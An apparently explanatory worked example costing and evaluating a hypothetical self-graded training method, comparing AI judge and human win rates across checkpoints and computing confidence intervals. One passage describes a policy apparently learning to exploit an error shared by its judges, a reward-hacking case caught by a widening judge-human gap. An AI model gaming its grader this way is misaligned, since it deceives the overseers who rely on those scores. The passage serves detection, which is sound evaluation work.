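In a hypothetical method, a pretrained model grades its own responses under written principles and trains on the grades. Its developer wants to know whether the resulting policy is about as good as one trained from the same model on existing human preference labels. The assumed costs are $3 for a human comparison (six minutes at $30 an hour) and one cent for a judge's verdict. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or four cents each.

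| Stage | Judge verdicts | Human comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten checkpoints: three judges compare 1,000 pairs at each, in both orders | 60,000 | 0 | $600 |
| Three of those checkpoints: people judge 300 of the pairs at each | 0 | 900 | $2,700 |
| After training: people judge 1,000 new pairs, and the judges compare these and 5,000 more | 36,000 | 1,000 | $3,360 |
| Second human rating for 200 of the new pairs, to measure agreement | 0 | 200 | $600 |
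| Total | 96,000 | 2,100 | $7,260 |

These costs exclude training the two policies and generating their responses. We also assume that the judges' combined verdict has the same error rates as the judge in the running example.

During training, the developer has people judge an early checkpoint, the last one and one in between where the judges' win rate begins to level off. Combining 300 human comparisons with the judges' other 700 verdicts gives a win rate accurate to about 5 points either way. That is too coarse to detect a small decline, but the gap between the judges and people can provide an earlier warning. Suppose the results are:

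| Checkpoint | Judges' win rate | People's win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 58% | 55% | 3 points |
| Middle | 64% | 57% | 7 points |
| Last | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

The policy's win rate with human raters falls by 5 points between the middle and last checkpoints, which could be chance. The gap grows from 3 points to 16, which is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the policy is learning to exploit an error the judges share with its own grading. The developer chooses the middle checkpoint.

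That choice used people's verdicts, so the 57% is no longer a held-out result and may be slightly too high. The final stage uses new prompts and new human comparisons, which also measure the judges' errors again on the chosen policy. Suppose people pick the chosen policy in 51% of the 1,000 new pairs, while the judges pick it in 60% of those pairs and 58.5% of the other 5,000. With 5,000 extra pairs instead of an unlimited number, the best weight is 0.47, and the estimate is 50.3%, with a 95% interval of 47.6% to 53.0%.

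Judging the extra 5,000 pairs costs $300 and improves precision as much as about 350 more human comparisons, which would cost $1,040. At four cents a verdict, judging those pairs would cost $1,200, so the developer would do better to pay for more human comparisons.

If the developer decided in advance that a win rate between 45% and 55% would count as equivalent, the policy passes, because the 90% interval runs from 48.1% to 52.5%. But the developer can't claim the policy is better than its rival. Detecting a true win rate of 52% would take about 3,400 human comparisons, even with unlimited verdicts from these judges, and the human work alone would cost more than $10,000.
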